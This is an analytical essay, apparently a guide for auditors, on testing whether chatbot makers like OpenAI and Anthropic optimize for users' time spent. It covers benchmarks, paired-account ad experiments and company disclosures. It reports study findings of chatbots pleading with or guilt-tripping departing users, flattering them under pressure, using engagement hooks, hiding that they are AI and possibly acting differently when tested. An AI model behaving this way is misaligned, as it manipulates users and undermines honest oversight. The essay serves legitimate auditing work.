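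For an optimization claim, this suggests asking what OpenAI checked before January 16. The company holds its own reward settings, launch rules and team goals, so checking would have been fairly easy. If it never checked, a regulator might have a case without proving that anyone optimized for time spent. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a post about principles is not advertising, or that the sentence describes the company's intentions and makes no objective claim about the product. The FTC normally asks companies privately for the evidence behind their claims, so outsiders may not learn that it has asked.

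### How time spent can rise when nobody targets it

Now suppose that a company means its pledge. Its graders never see usage data, and nobody looks at time spent when choosing what to launch. For each launch the team builds several candidates, tests them and releases the one with the highest retention. If versions that bring people back also tend to keep them longer, time spent will rise anyway, by an average of

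*r* × *σ* × *m*(*n*) per launch.

Here *r* is the correlation, across candidates, between the effect on retention and the effect on time spent, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the candidates' effects on time spent. *m*(*n*) is the expected value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is 0 for one candidate, 0.56 for two, 1.163 for five and 1.54 for ten.

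The winner's effect on retention is, on average, *m*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean. A candidate one standard deviation above the mean on retention is, on average, *r* standard deviations above the mean on time spent. The winner is therefore, on average, *r* × *m*(*n*) standard deviations above the mean on time spent, and converting this to a percentage gives the formula.

With invented inputs of five candidates, a correlation of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 1.5%, the expected rise is 0.6 × 1.5% × 1.163, or about 1.05% per launch. Five such launches compound to a rise of about 5.3%.

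The calculation assumes that effects follow a normal distribution, that the average candidate leaves time spent unchanged, and that gains last. It also assumes that each launch has five fresh candidates and that the test measures retention perfectly. If random error made up half of the variance in measured retention, the rise in time spent per launch would shrink to about 0.74%. Even with the original inputs, time spent would fall in roughly one launch out of five, so an auditor would learn little from a single launch.

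Pinterest, an image-sharing service, has reported that time spent rose when it optimized for getting users to return. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025) describes training Pinterest's recommendation model to favour images that people would save and later come back to. In a two-month A/B test with about 12 million users in each group, the number of active users rose by 0.10% and total time spent rose by 0.39%. These effects are much smaller than those in the invented example. With a standard deviation of 0.3%, five launches would add only about 1%.

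We can't get *r* from one test, and other evidence conflicts. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026), a later Pinterest study, found that people came back sooner after longer sessions, typically about 2.7 hours sooner after sessions above 20 minutes than after those below. But keen users may both stay longer and return sooner, and the correlation between sessions could differ from the correlation between candidate versions. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, a 2024 study of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, found nearly the reverse. The people who started the most sessions had shorter ones, and those with very long sessions started fewer.

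The Chai experiment described earlier shows another way time can rise. Irvine and colleagues compared three schemes, which lengthened conversations by an average of 14.7%. The scheme with the best retention lengthened them by 16.8%, so choosing the winner on retention added only about two percentage points. Most of the increase came from what the schemes had in common, which the formula leaves out because it assumes that the average candidate has no effect.

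Something similar can happen during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a hypothetical example in which better answers tend to be longer because they are more informative. A reward model may then learn to favour length itself, and training would produce longer answers that take more time to read but are no better.

A company could estimate *r* from its own records. According to *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023), technology companies log the effects of A/B tests on both quick measurements and long-term outcomes, and can use these logs to decide which quick measurements to trust.

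### Whether this is optimizing for time spent

In ordinary English, to optimize for something is to choose options because they increase it. A baker who picks recipes by taste may end up using more butter, but isn't optimizing for butter. By that standard, the company in the invented example is telling the truth. An auditor could test this by comparing candidates that had similar retention but different effects on time spent. If the company consistently launched the one that increased time spent more, time spent was probably influencing the choice.

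The answer changes if the company uses time spent as a stand-in for retention. Retention is slow to measure, and experiments often can't detect small changes in it, so teams rely on measurements that respond faster. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) works out how much weight experimenters should give a fast measurement, such as engagement, alongside the outcome the business wants. If the fast measurement is time spent, extra minutes count in favor of a launch. This would contradict the claim as written above, even though the company wants minutes only because they predict return visits.

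The case is harder if the company never uses time spent but sees it rise after every launch and carries on. I would still call the sentence literally true. But a user who took it as a promise about their own time would have reason to complain, and the company could easily have added a limit on increases.

OpenAI's best answer is that return visits measure usefulness. People who come back a week later have had time to find out whether the advice worked, which they can't know when they press the thumbs-up button. People who keep getting bad answers can switch to a competitor. OpenAI also wrote in August 2025 that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. On this view, if people spend more time with ChatGPT because it can help with more of their problems, OpenAI could stop the increase only by making ChatGPT worse.

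This is a reasonable argument for looking at return visits, but a weaker one for choosing models by them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually put as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens, and each could affect return visits:

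- Choosing the highest score also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) notes that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives.
- A relationship that holds in the normal range can fail at the extremes. Opening a chatbot three times a week may be a sign that it is useful, and opening it sixty times a day may be a sign of dependence.
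- A company can raise the measure directly, for example by sending more notifications, without making the product more useful.
- People with their own aims can exploit the measure. A team whose bonus depends on return visits might spread over two days an answer that it could give in one.

The first of these can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose that a candidate's effect on return visits is the sum of two independent parts, usefulness and habit, which vary equally. Choosing the best of five candidates by return visits raises both usefulness and habit by an average of 0.82 standard deviations. If the company could select for usefulness directly, usefulness would rise by 1.16. OpenAI's claim that its choices make ChatGPT more useful and critics' claim that they make it more habit-forming would then both be true.

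The outcome can be worse if a few candidates have very large effects unrelated to usefulness. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the law is weak when the gap between measure and goal follows a normal distribution. But if extreme gaps are common enough, the candidates with the highest scores tend to be worse than those just below them. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also distinguishes effects of different strength. Nobody outside the companies knows which case applies to chatbots. A company could find out by checking the candidates that most increased return visits against careful independent ratings of how much they helped.

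Session length raises the same difficulty. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one that weighs the value of staying against other things to do. If only the second were involved, it would often be reasonable to assume that longer sessions mean happier users, but the impulsive one may lead people to stay longer than they think worthwhile.

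### Deciding beforehand what each piece of evidence is worth

Investigators can easily convince themselves that whatever they found is important. They can guard against this by writing down, before they look, how likely each finding would be if the company did optimize for time spent and how likely if it didn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and a finding with a ratio of 1 isn't evidence either way.

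In an invented example, an auditor initially estimates a 25% chance, or odds of 1 to 3, that a company optimizes for time spent. The auditor expects to find a dashboard of minutes per user at 90% of companies that do and 60% of companies that don't, since companies also need the figure to plan computing capacity. Finding a dashboard therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5 (90/60), which raises them to 1 to 2, or 33%. A launch memo that praises a version for longer sessions is much stronger evidence. If the auditor expects such a memo at 40% of companies that optimize for time spent and 4% of those that don't, also finding one multiplies the odds by 10, which raises them to 5 to 1, or 83%.

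Not finding the memo is also evidence, but only if the search could have found it. Here the ratio is 60% divided by 96%, or about 0.63, which would lower the probability from 33% to about 24%. If the company chose which files to hand over, the ratio would be much closer to 1, so the probability would fall by less.

OpenAI's figures on teenagers are an example of weak evidence. An average under 15 minutes a day is about as likely whether or not the company is trying to increase it, because a single average doesn't show which way the company wants it to move. Geo News also relayed OpenAI's finding that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or left within five minutes. Without a group that saw no reminder, we can't tell how many would have left anyway.

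Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if each finding adds independent information. Four articles that repeat one leaked memo count as a single finding. If the memo has a ratio of 3, counting it four times would give 81 instead of 3. Overlap can be hard to see when sources are unnamed. Some of the employees who spoke to the New York Times about GPT-4o may also have spoken to the Wall Street Journal, so the two accounts may not be fully independent. If an employee learned of a decision only from a document, the employee's account and the document also count as one finding.

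### Four possible verdicts

An investigator should be able to end with one of these, stated for a particular level and period:

- Supported: the investigator searched the records where contradicting evidence would probably be, found none, and found positive evidence such as launch rules that give no credit for time spent.
- Contradicted: reliable evidence matches something on the list of contradictions drawn up at the start.
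- Misleading though literally true: the exact words hold, but reasonable users take them to mean something false that matters to them.
- Not checkable on present evidence: what is available would look much the same whether the claim was true or false.

OpenAI's statement currently belongs in the last group. Reporters have found an internal goal for daily active users and evidence that return visits were a factor in a launch, both from 2025. No public document shows that OpenAI rewards time spent, and no outsider has described searching the records that would show it.

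To conclude that the sentence is misleading, an investigator would need to know whether OpenAI still chooses between versions of ChatGPT partly by how often users return, and what users think the sentence means. OpenAI knows the first, and anyone with a modest budget could study the second. A survey could show half its participants the January principle and the other half a neutral description of ChatGPT, then ask both groups whether OpenAI tries to get people to use ChatGPT more often. If far more people in the first group said no, that would be evidence that the sentence leads people to infer a broader promise than it contains.

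## Testing the product from outside

Outsiders can start gathering evidence on a claim like OpenAI's without the company's help. Scripted tests should come first, because they take little work and show which behaviours to investigate further. Comparing paired accounts takes more work but can establish what causes a behaviour. Measuring the same behaviour for months can show when it changed.

### Scripted tests

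A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies. For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts meant to provoke six kinds of manipulative or harmful behaviour and sent them to 14 models. Three of those models also graded the replies. The behaviours appeared in 48% of replies on average, and the one called "user retention" in 77%. The models are long out of date, so these figures don't describe current ones, but the "user retention" label still shows why it is important to read a benchmark's definitions. A reply counted as "user retention" if the chatbot tried to foster a sense of friendship, and *DarkBench* did not measure whether users stayed longer or came back.

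*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye, which is closer to testing for time spent. GPT-4o played the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps, saying goodbye after four exchanges. The abstract calls these 1,200 goodbyes "real farewells", though the user was simulated. Five of the apps answered with guilt, pleading or a similar tactic in 37.4% of cases, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, and including it lowers the average to 31%.

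The researchers then tested whether such replies work. They had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot built for the experiment, say goodbye, and receive a randomly assigned reply.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent (average) | Further seconds spent (average) |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 0.23 | 16 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |
| Role-played physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 |
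| A demand for an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| A complaint that the user is leaving so soon | 0.98 | 43 |
| A plea not to be abandoned | 0.93 | 42 |

Curiosity and anger explained some of the extra activity, but enjoyment didn't explain the extra time. In a sample of the people who kept writing, three quarters repeated that they wanted to leave. A company that selected versions for session length could therefore end up with replies like these even if users disliked them. The effect on total time would be smaller than the table suggests because most people never say goodbye, and only 11.5% of conversations on Flourish contained a farewell.

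Newer benchmarks use longer conversations. Those in *SPINE* (2026) run for up to 25 turns. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a model plays a user who presses for a preferred answer over five messages, adapting to each reply. Across 390 scenarios, the share in which a chatbot gave way or flattered the user ranged from 26.2% for Grok 4.6 to 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the failures that the grader cited, 94% came after the chatbot's first reply, so a test with a single question would miss most of them. The *FIGS* rates measure behavior under pressure, however, and are a poor guide to ordinary use. *FIGS* also started with two versions of each scenario and, where another model failed only one, kept the version it failed.

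They also used 110 scenarios to test whether a chatbot acknowledges what the user feels. Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic of the eight models, also acknowledged feelings least often. When a system prompt told GPT-6-Astra to put accuracy first, its sycophancy failures fell from 27.4% to 3.1%, but its failures to acknowledge feelings rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. Someone who measured only sycophancy would have missed that increase.

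*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the most relevant benchmark for claims about engagement. It has 969 opening messages, of which a third are real messages to ChatGPT and the rest were rewritten from such conversations. For each message, the researchers listed which of nine rules a chatbot might break. One rule forbids "engagement hooks", which are tactics that extend the conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the 3,147 checks, GPT-6-Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. These rates also cover flattery, invented life stories and failures to admit to being an AI, so an auditor of a pledge about time spent should look at the score for hooks alone.

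Companies can also train on a public test. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026, four months before those three models came out. But they kept another 229 conversations secret, and Grok-4.7 and GPT-6-Astra still had the lowest failure rates on those (20.1% and 24.0%). So the improvement also appears on questions the companies couldn't have seen.

Rerunning the FIGS sycophancy test changed failure rates by three to five points, so small differences between scores mean little. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that benchmarks usually fix the wording and number of the user's objections, although earlier work found that phrasing a claim as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes measured sycophancy. It also repeats the criticism that many automatic graders have never been checked against human judgement. Pulipaka and colleagues checked theirs,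 and it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. In the DarkBench study, the Gemini grader appeared lenient towards other Gemini models when they promoted their maker's products.

### Paired accounts: does advertising change the answers?

To find out whether advertising affects a chatbot's answers, a tester needs to compare two sets of accounts that differ only in whether they get ads. A benchmark score can't show this, because it doesn't reveal what the chatbot would have written without advertising. It also helps to compare two accounts with identical settings, which shows how much answers vary by chance.

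ChatGPT is fairly easy to test because OpenAI says users on the Free plan can opt out of ads if they accept fewer free messages a day. Comparing free accounts with and without ads is better than comparing free and paid accounts, which may differ in other ways, including the model. Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, offer no such choice, since Google includes ads there by default for all users, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026).

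A test could go like this:

1. Open several hundred adult Free accounts in the same country, with the same settings and no history. Opt a random half of them out of ads.
2. Run a pilot to find everyday questions that often bring up ads, and list the brands that advertise. OpenAI keeps ads away from health, mental health and politics, so questions on those subjects are no use here.
3. Send the same questions from both halves at the same times, each in a new conversation, and stay below the lower message limit.
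4. Strip the ads from the saved pages. Graders who don't know which half an answer came from then record whether it names a listed brand.
5. Compare the share of answers that name one.

Outsiders can't tell whether ads influence answers by looking for answers that match the ad below them, though this would be much quicker. *CHO-Bench* (Zhang, Fei and Xiao, 2026) reproduces a case in which a user asked how to build muscle. ChatGPT discussed protein, and an ad for high-protein meals appeared under the answer. We'd expect that match even if ads had no influence on answers, because OpenAI chooses ads to fit the conversation.

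The test needs a lot of conversations. If *p*₁ is the share of answers that name a listed brand without ads and *p*₂ the share with ads, the number needed in each half is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5% when ads have no effect. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting the effect if it is real, at 80%. To detect a rise from 10% to 12%, the tester needs 7.84 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,800 conversations in each half. Detecting a rise to 11% takes about 14,700, because halving the difference nearly quadruples the number. If the tester runs 3,800 in each half and finds no difference, the result is still consistent with a rise of up to about 1.3 percentage points.

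The formula treats every conversation as independent, but conversations from the same account may resemble each other. If each account holds 38 conversations and the correlation between them is 0.02, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 + 37 × 0.02 = 1.74, to about 6,700 conversations from 176 accounts in each half. Asking both halves the same questions reduces the number needed if the analysis compares answers question by question, which removes some of the noise.

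The pilot matters because ads are rare. Zhang and colleagues use a dataset in which Lurie and colleagues recorded 3,602 ads across 127,801 US conversations, fewer than three per hundred. If ads influence only the answers they appear under, a two-point rise in those answers would average out to less than 0.06 points across questions asked at random, and a tester would need about 4.5 million conversations in each half to detect it. The tester also has to choose a single measure in advance, because someone who tests 50 brands separately should expect two or three false alarms even if advertising has no effect.

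The wording of the questions also matters. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues found most of 23 models would recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much when the operator's instructions gently encouraged it. This shows that steering is easy to arrange, but it isn't evidence that any chatbot company does it. The 2026 paper, a follow-up study, found that a short request for a table defeats the steering, and that the strongest countermeasure cut the rate of sponsored recommendations 47-fold across ten open-source models. A researcher who asks for tables because they are easy to grade could therefore erase the effect the test is meant to detect.

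Because chance decided which accounts got ads, a clear difference between the two halves' answers would mean that the ad setting changed them. OpenAI would then have to explain how that fits its promise that ads do not influence answers. Finding no difference would be less conclusive, because the test detects only influence that occurs while ChatGPT is writing an answer. If OpenAI had trained the model to favour advertisers, both halves would get the same biased answers. A tester could look for that bias by tracking how often ChatGPT names a brand before and after the brand starts advertising, and comparing the change with that of similar brands that never advertise.

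### Tracking a product over time

A benchmark is more useful when someone runs it repeatedly with the same prompts and grader. Huang and colleagues' scores show how quickly products can change. Grok went from the highest failure rate of any model they tested, 67.3%, to the lowest in 19 months, while the Claude Opus models' rate fell only from 30.8% to 28.6% between February and September 2026. The overall failure rate can also fall while failures on one rule rise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of failing to disclose that it was an AI was 16.3 points higher than the previous version's.

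Even a weekly test could have missed the GPT-4o update known as HH, which was available for less than a week. A daily test can be small if the change is large. By the formula above, about 160 conversations a day are enough to detect a rise in flattery from 30% to 45%. But someone who runs a test at the 5% significance level every day will get a false alarm about every 20 days even if nothing changes. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long the monitoring goes on.

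Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, applied tests of this kind to posts in the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit. They collected 137,154 posts by 89,346 people, from December 2022 to November 2025, and had a model label the topics. Posts about feeling attached to the chatbot rose from 0.6% of the total in January 2023 to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Posts about using it for emotional support or therapy rose from 0.7% to 3.0% by November 2025. Both began to climb around the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. (The method looked for turning points only at the dates of twelve model releases, so it was bound to pick one of those.)

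The monitoring method of Dai and colleagues would have raised an alert about therapy posts on October 29, 2024, which the paper describes as months before OpenAI publicly acknowledged the impact. But OpenAI had already discussed emotional reliance as a possible concern in its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, as the paper points out in an appendix. The forum posts were an early sign that the concern was becoming real. The researchers ran the monitor afterwards, when they knew that therapy was a topic worth watching. A version that relied on their earliest set of topics raised no alert.

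People post about what strikes them, so the share of posts on a subject is a poor estimate of how often it comes up in use. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, at least 30.5% of the complaints on the forum involved emotional attachment or support. By OpenAI's count, such subjects made up only 1.9% of messages. An auditor would want both figures, since the first measures what users complain about and the second measures what they discuss with the product.

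Users can export their chat logs and donate them to researchers, who can then study what the chatbot wrote to real people with its memory of them in place. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) studied logs from people who reported psychological harm, some of whom had exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. The romance may have kept people talking, but people who already wanted a long conversation may also have been more likely to turn it romantic. The donors were unusual users, so we can't estimate from their logs how often this happens among users in general.

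Researchers can also experiment on a product without the company's consent by recruiting volunteers. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues had more than a thousand users of the social network X install a browser extension that reordered the posts in their feeds, and measured how this changed their feelings towards political opponents. A similar extension could record how long volunteers use a chatbot and, for a random half of them, hide the offers to continue that often end its answers. Comparing the two halves would show how the offers affect time spent, which a benchmark can't measure. The extension would only work in a browser, though, and many people use chatbots through phone apps.

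### Practical obstacles

New test accounts have no history, but the users auditors are most concerned about may have talked to the chatbot for a year. This difference could make a product look better than it is. *Pander Score* (2026) cites Jain and colleagues, who found that context from earlier interactions often increases sycophancy. Testers can give accounts an invented history, as long as both accounts in a pair get the same one.

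Companies also change models and system prompts without announcing it, and show different versions to different users. Testers should therefore alternate between the two halves of the test. If they finished one half before starting the other, an update in between would look like an effect of advertising. They should also save every answer with its date.

Many benchmarks test the model through an API, which lets developers send it prompts from their own software. This is convenient, but it leaves out the app's system prompt, memory and ads. Kran and colleagues noted that they couldn't test the private system prompts of chatbot products. Checking a claim about ChatGPT therefore requires at least some tests in ChatGPT itself.

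Terms of service may restrict automated use or multiple accounts, and a company can close accounts that break its rules, so researchers need legal advice before they start. Having volunteers send the questions from their own accounts avoids part of this problem, but their account histories may affect the answers. Models may also behave differently if a conversation looks like a test, which is a reason to use realistic prompts. Seven people who tried to tell Huang and colleagues' rewritten messages from real ones usually guessed wrong, but a model might detect differences that people miss.

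### What behaviour can reveal about a company's aim

Suppose a careful test shows that a chatbot tries to make users feel guilty when they say goodbye. The company may have rewarded the model for longer conversations, or chosen to launch this version because it led to them. It may instead have trained the model on users' approval, and users liked a chatbot that seemed to miss them. Or the model may be imitating people, since its training text includes many characters who beg others not to leave. The reply could be the same in every case, so the test can show how the product treats users but can't identify the cause.

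Researchers sometimes read too much about a company's intentions into how its product behaves. Kran and colleagues wrote that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, though they had only prompts and replies as evidence. De Freitas and colleagues found no manipulative tactics in Flourish and took this as support for their assumption that a company's intentions shape how its app behaves. Chai is an awkward case for that view, because it had openly described how it optimized for engagement, yet in their figures it used manipulative tactics least of the five apps that used any. On apps where users create the characters, some of the pleading may also come from whoever wrote the character.

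*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that flattery can arise without anyone rewarding it. The researchers studied three small models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training, and ran three sycophancy tests on every copy. After learning to imitate selected answers, but before any training on preferences, each model already scored at least 92% as high for sycophancy as it would after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

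Imitation of ordinary human text doesn't explain all of this either. On the test of social sycophancy, the three models averaged about 47% after learning only to predict text, and 78% after also learning to imitate the selected answers. Yang and colleagues therefore hold developers, who choose those answers, more responsible than users' preferences. None of these models learned from the ratings of millions of live users, as GPT-4o did, so the study doesn't contradict OpenAI's account of HH. But an auditor who finds flattery can't assume that a reward for approval caused it. Companies may also produce flattery while aiming at something else. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in *Nature* in April 2026 that training models to be warm can make them more sycophantic.

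As evidence about a company's aim, then, flattery by itself has a likelihood ratio not far above 1, because it is common whatever the company wants. Some outside tests can do better, by looking for patterns that imitation wouldn't produce:

- A tester can compare the app with the same model reached through the API. If the guilt appears only in the app, the company has probably added something to the product that causes it, such as an instruction in the system prompt.
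- Paired accounts can show whether the behaviour depends on money. If a chatbot pleads more with users whose subscriptions are about to expire, imitation of human text is a poor explanation, because a model doesn't know a user's billing date unless the company's systems supply it.
- A tester can publish the result and wait. Grok's improvement suggests that a company can reduce such behaviour within a few releases. One that leaves a well-publicized hook in place through several of them has at least decided to tolerate it, and investigators then know which launches to ask about.

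## Getting product metrics disclosed, and reading them

Outsiders can test whether a chatbot pleads with users who try to leave, but they need the company's own measurements to learn how much longer those users stay and whether managers count the extra minutes as a success. Companies publish some of these measurements voluntarily, some because they are selling shares, and a few because a law requires it.

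### Numbers that companies volunteer

OpenAI gave no figures when it reported in March 2026 that its advertising test had no impact on trust. As with paired accounts, finding no difference may only mean the sample was too small. If OpenAI surveyed 10,000 people who saw ads and 10,000 who didn't, and 70% of each group said they trusted ChatGPT, the true difference could still be about 1.3 percentage points in either direction. In a product with hundreds of millions of users, that would be several million people.

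OpenAI's trust result also depends on whom it asked, since people who dislike ads can opt out or pay to avoid them. If OpenAI measured trust only among people who still saw ads, it left out many of those who minded them most. The low dismissal rate OpenAI reported is ambiguous too, because people who have learned to ignore ads have no need to dismiss them.

In the same post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's answers "are optimized based on what's most helpful to you", but it named no measure of helpfulness. It does promise to tell advertisers how many views and clicks their ads receive.

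Two days after OpenAI published its pledge on time spent, its chief financial officer described usage quite differently. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026) reported record numbers of daily and weekly users. She wrote that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit", usage becomes deeper and more persistent, and that this predictability strengthens the platform's economics. The post is evidence that OpenAI benefits from habitual use. It isn't evidence that any team had a goal of producing it, because almost any finance chief would welcome predictable customers.

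The two records don't even show that the habit was growing. Suppose weekly users rise from 800 million to 900 million, and daily users from 400 million to 430 million. Both are records, but the share of weekly users who use the product on an average day has fallen from 50% to 48%. A reader needs both numbers for the same period to calculate that share, and Friar gave neither.

A company can volunteer something more useful. In early 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told investors that changes to Facebook, including showing fewer viral videos, had cut time spent by roughly 50 million hours a day. That was around two minutes for each of its about 1.4 billion daily users. He gave the size of the drop in hours and explained its cause, and investors might have disliked the news, so the disclosure was better evidence than a record high. But it didn't reveal what Facebook was trying to raise instead.

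The technical documents that companies publish with their models don't supply the missing information. In *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?*, Aaronson and Moreno (2026) re-examined the companies behind the four chatbots from their 2025 comparison. The technical reports described training methods, in DeepSeek's case at length, but explained little about how the companies tune a model in response to risks to individual users. None of the four companies' websites named a person or body accountable for responsible AI.

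### Which numbers would be worth having

Averages hide the heavy users whom critics worry about most. In an invented example, 950 of 1,000 people use a chatbot for 8 minutes a day and the other 50 use it for three hours, so the average is 16.6 minutes. After a new version is released, the 950 drop to 6 minutes and the 50 rise to three and a half hours. The company could truthfully announce that people were spending less time with its product on average, because the average fell to 16.2 minutes, even though the heaviest users' share of all time spent rose from 54% to 65%.

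The most useful disclosure is the distribution of minutes per account, reported at the median, the 90th percentile (the level only a tenth of accounts exceed), the 99th and the 99.9th. The highest percentiles matter because a small share of a large product's users is still many people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. At 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people.

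Figures for minors need to be separate, because adults would dominate any total. OpenAI can produce them, because it already withholds ads from accounts whose users it predicts are under 18. Any published figure for teenagers should include the error rate of that prediction. If OpenAI misclassifies many teenagers as adults, and those teenagers are the heavier users, the figure will be too low.

The same numbers broken down by model version would come closer to showing what a product is optimized for. If OpenAI had published daily return rates by version in April 2025, outsiders could have seen how much more often HH brought people back. The comparison is valid only if the company assigned users to versions at random, because the first people to get a new version may be the company's keenest customers.

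Definitions also have to stay the same over time. Three former officials of the FTC and the US consumer finance regulator, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), criticized OpenAI's October 2025 figures as a single snapshot of measurements the company selected itself. OpenAI had warned that "future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones." If they aren't comparable, nobody can use them to check whether the problem is shrinking. In 2024, Meta stopped reporting Facebook's daily users and kept only the total across its apps, so growth in one app can now hide a decline in another.

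The former officials also listed questions for companies, and several concern targets:

- How often did safety reviews override monetization priorities in the past year?
- What percentage of staff performance metrics include reducing sycophancy?
- Did the company design its memory features to increase engagement or subscription revenue?
- How does the length of a session affect how sycophantic the answers are?
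- What percentage of the training data rewards agreement or flattery?

The first two questions have short answers that a later investigator could compare with company records. The last question is harder to answer than it looks, because someone first has to decide which training examples reward flattery. The GPT-4o update showed that a rating can reward flattery without anyone intending it.

### What a share offering brings out

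Companies that sell shares to the US public must disclose more, and investors can sue them over material falsehoods. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, requires these companies to disclose information they believe is necessary to understand their financial condition and results, according to the law firm Mintz's *SEC Guidance on Key Performance Indicators and Metrics in MD&A* (2020). *SEC Issues Guidance on the Use of Key Performance Indicators and Metrics*, by the law firm Proskauer, notes the agency's emphasis on critical variables that management uses to run the business. The SEC's *Commission Guidance on Management's Discussion and Analysis* (2020) asks companies to define each metric they publish, explain how they calculate it and disclose material changes in method.

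The duty doesn't require companies to publish every internal goal. A company could base every launch decision on a target for return visits and still judge that investors can understand its finances without knowing that target. The duty is most likely to help when the metric drives revenue, as minutes of use do for a company that sells ads. The law firm Troutman, in *AI Token Costs and MD&A Disclosure*, has advised companies that buy AI to consider whether the usage figures they track internally are key performance indicators that they must disclose. An AI company that tracks daily users should presumably consider the same question.

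The filing a company makes before listing its shares can show how it earns money. Anthropic's filing of October 2026 showed revenue from metered usage and subscriptions, with no advertising tier, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue and no plan to sell ads*. This supports the company's February statement about ads, and the company is legally liable for the accounts in a filing in a way it mostly isn't for a blog post.

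*Anthropic*, a report by the investment-research firm Sacra, summarizes the amended filing. Usage-based charges brought in 79% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions brought in 21%. Over the preceding twelve months, about 11,900 customers who spent at least $100,000 each supplied 74% of revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. Large customers spent an average of roughly $2.2 million each, and small ones $230. A similar breakdown of minutes of use, rather than revenue, would answer many of the questions above.

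These figures also show where Anthropic's incentives lie. It earns little from holding an ordinary person's attention, but most of its revenue grows with the number of tokens customers use. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which it bills most usage. It also charges $0.08 for each hour that an agent is active in one of its developer services. A more relevant question for Anthropic is therefore whether its agents do more work than a task needs.

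Anthropic stated in its IPO filing that its newest Opus model had cut customers' costs per task by about 40% compared with the previous one. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, called this one of the few concrete product figures in the document. Cost per task is the number of tokens times the price per token. If the price had halved and the model used 20% more tokens, the cost would also have fallen by 40% (0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6). Customers would be better off in either case, but only a fall in tokens would show that the model had become less wordy or wasteful.

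Readers of the filing can't tell these apart because it omits token volumes and revenue per token, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*. They noted that the SEC requires oil and gas producers to report output, average prices and average production costs under common definitions. They proposed the same kind of reporting for AI companies, starting with a common definition of a token.

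Even revenue depends on definitions. According to a Reuters Breakingviews passage that Willison (2026) quoted in May, Anthropic calculated its "run-rate revenue" by multiplying the last 28 days of usage-based sales by 13 and adding 12 times its monthly subscription income. Sacra estimated annualized revenue of $80 billion at the end of October, while multiplying the third quarter's reported revenue by four gives $68 billion. Both figures are for the same fast-growing company, so someone who compared one company's annualized estimate with four times another's quarterly revenue would learn very little.

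According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that 5–7% of its revenue over the nine months came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms. This bears on conflicts between revenue and safety because enforcing those rules costs the company money. An investigator could check whether enforcement weakens when sales fall.

The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also contain a kind of optimization target. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty is legally meaningful, but it has no metric, so almost any launch decision would be compatible with it.

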